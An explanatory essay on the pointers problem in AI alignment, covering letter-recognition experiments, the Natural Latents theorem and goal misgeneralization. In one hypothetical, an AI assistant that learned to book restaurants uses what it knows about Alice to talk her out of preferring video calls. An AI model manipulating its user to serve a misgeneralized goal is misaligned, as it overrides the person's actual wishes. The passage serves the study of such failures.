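In a test where half the sequences were "fnord", the method was right 99.88% of the time. It averaged 99.09% on 2,000 other words and random strings. The researchers then replaced the letters with photographs, using apples for "a" and beds for "f". Accuracy fell to 85.49%, and the network identified 24% of individual photographs correctly. A similar network trained with labels identified 33%, so the small network, rather than the missing labels, caused much of the difficulty.

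This is an advance on the problem of the gosling's genes, because it shows that known relations between things can replace a detector for each one. But letters are much easier than objects in the world, because there are only 26 of them, they arrive one at a time, and their order follows stable statistics that the designers already know. Pickett and colleagues note that a similar table for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries. The network also takes no action beyond recognising the word.

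A more basic difference is that the method never has to distinguish a real thing from a decoy, because a convincing picture of an "f" is an "f". It only has to identify which symbol an appearance stands for. A convincing picture of a diamond is not a diamond, so a system that pursues diamonds has to tell the two apart. Relations could help with that too, since a real diamond scratches glass and a photograph doesn't, but the system would then need information about how diamonds behave as well as how they look.

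### Would a better understanding of objects solve the problem?

The maze agents were small networks that had seen little except mazes. An optimist can reply that today's most capable models must have some concept of a diamond apart from its appearance, because they can explain why a photograph of a diamond is not a diamond.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives evidence that different minds tend to form similar concepts. Children learn new words from a few examples, which suggests they already had suitable concepts. Researchers who look inside neural networks also find concepts that people can recognise, and separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways.

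They then prove when one mind's concept must have a counterpart in another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and each has a concept that fully explains the connection between the two sets. If either set alone is also enough to work out the value of Alice's concept, she can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's. The temperature of the gas in a room meets both conditions. A thermometer at either end of the room will show it, and once you know the temperature, the details at one end tell you nothing more about the other.

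The proof relies on the idea that anything both sets of observations reveal must be part of the connection between them. Bob's concept explains that whole connection, so it must contain the information in Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of concept has this guarantee, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

This would ease the pointers problem, because a person's concept of a tree would then have a counterpart in the AI. But the guarantee depends on which observations the person and the AI share. If both have only photographs taken from above, the concept that meets the conditions may be "launcher-shaped thing", which includes wooden copies. Weight could affect the concept only if the observations also included evidence of it, such as the depth of a vehicle's tracks.

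The theory is also at an early stage. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says the existing work has big gaps and too few examples worked out precisely. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey page on this line of research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

Even if the optimist is right about concepts, an AI that knows a decoy is a decoy will avoid it only if its goal refers to the real object. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that Alice prefers video calls, but its goal is to book restaurants, so it uses what it knows about her to try to talk her into going. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that a better model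 of the world can make an agent pursue a wrong goal more competently.

A developer might try to find the right concept inside the network and attach the goal to it, as Cannell proposed with proxy matching. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) suggests this will be difficult, because it found that changing one internal feature of a network often affects many concepts, even in idealised conditions. A developer who strengthened "diamond" might also strengthen "looks like a diamond".

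The rejoinder is correct, but good concepts still help. A user can tell a capable model to protect the diamond and ignore pictures of it, an instruction nobody could give the maze agents. Such a model may also need fewer training examples that separate the object from its appearance, because it already has a concept for each. The rewards in those examples must still depend on the object itself, so somebody has to know where the real diamond is.
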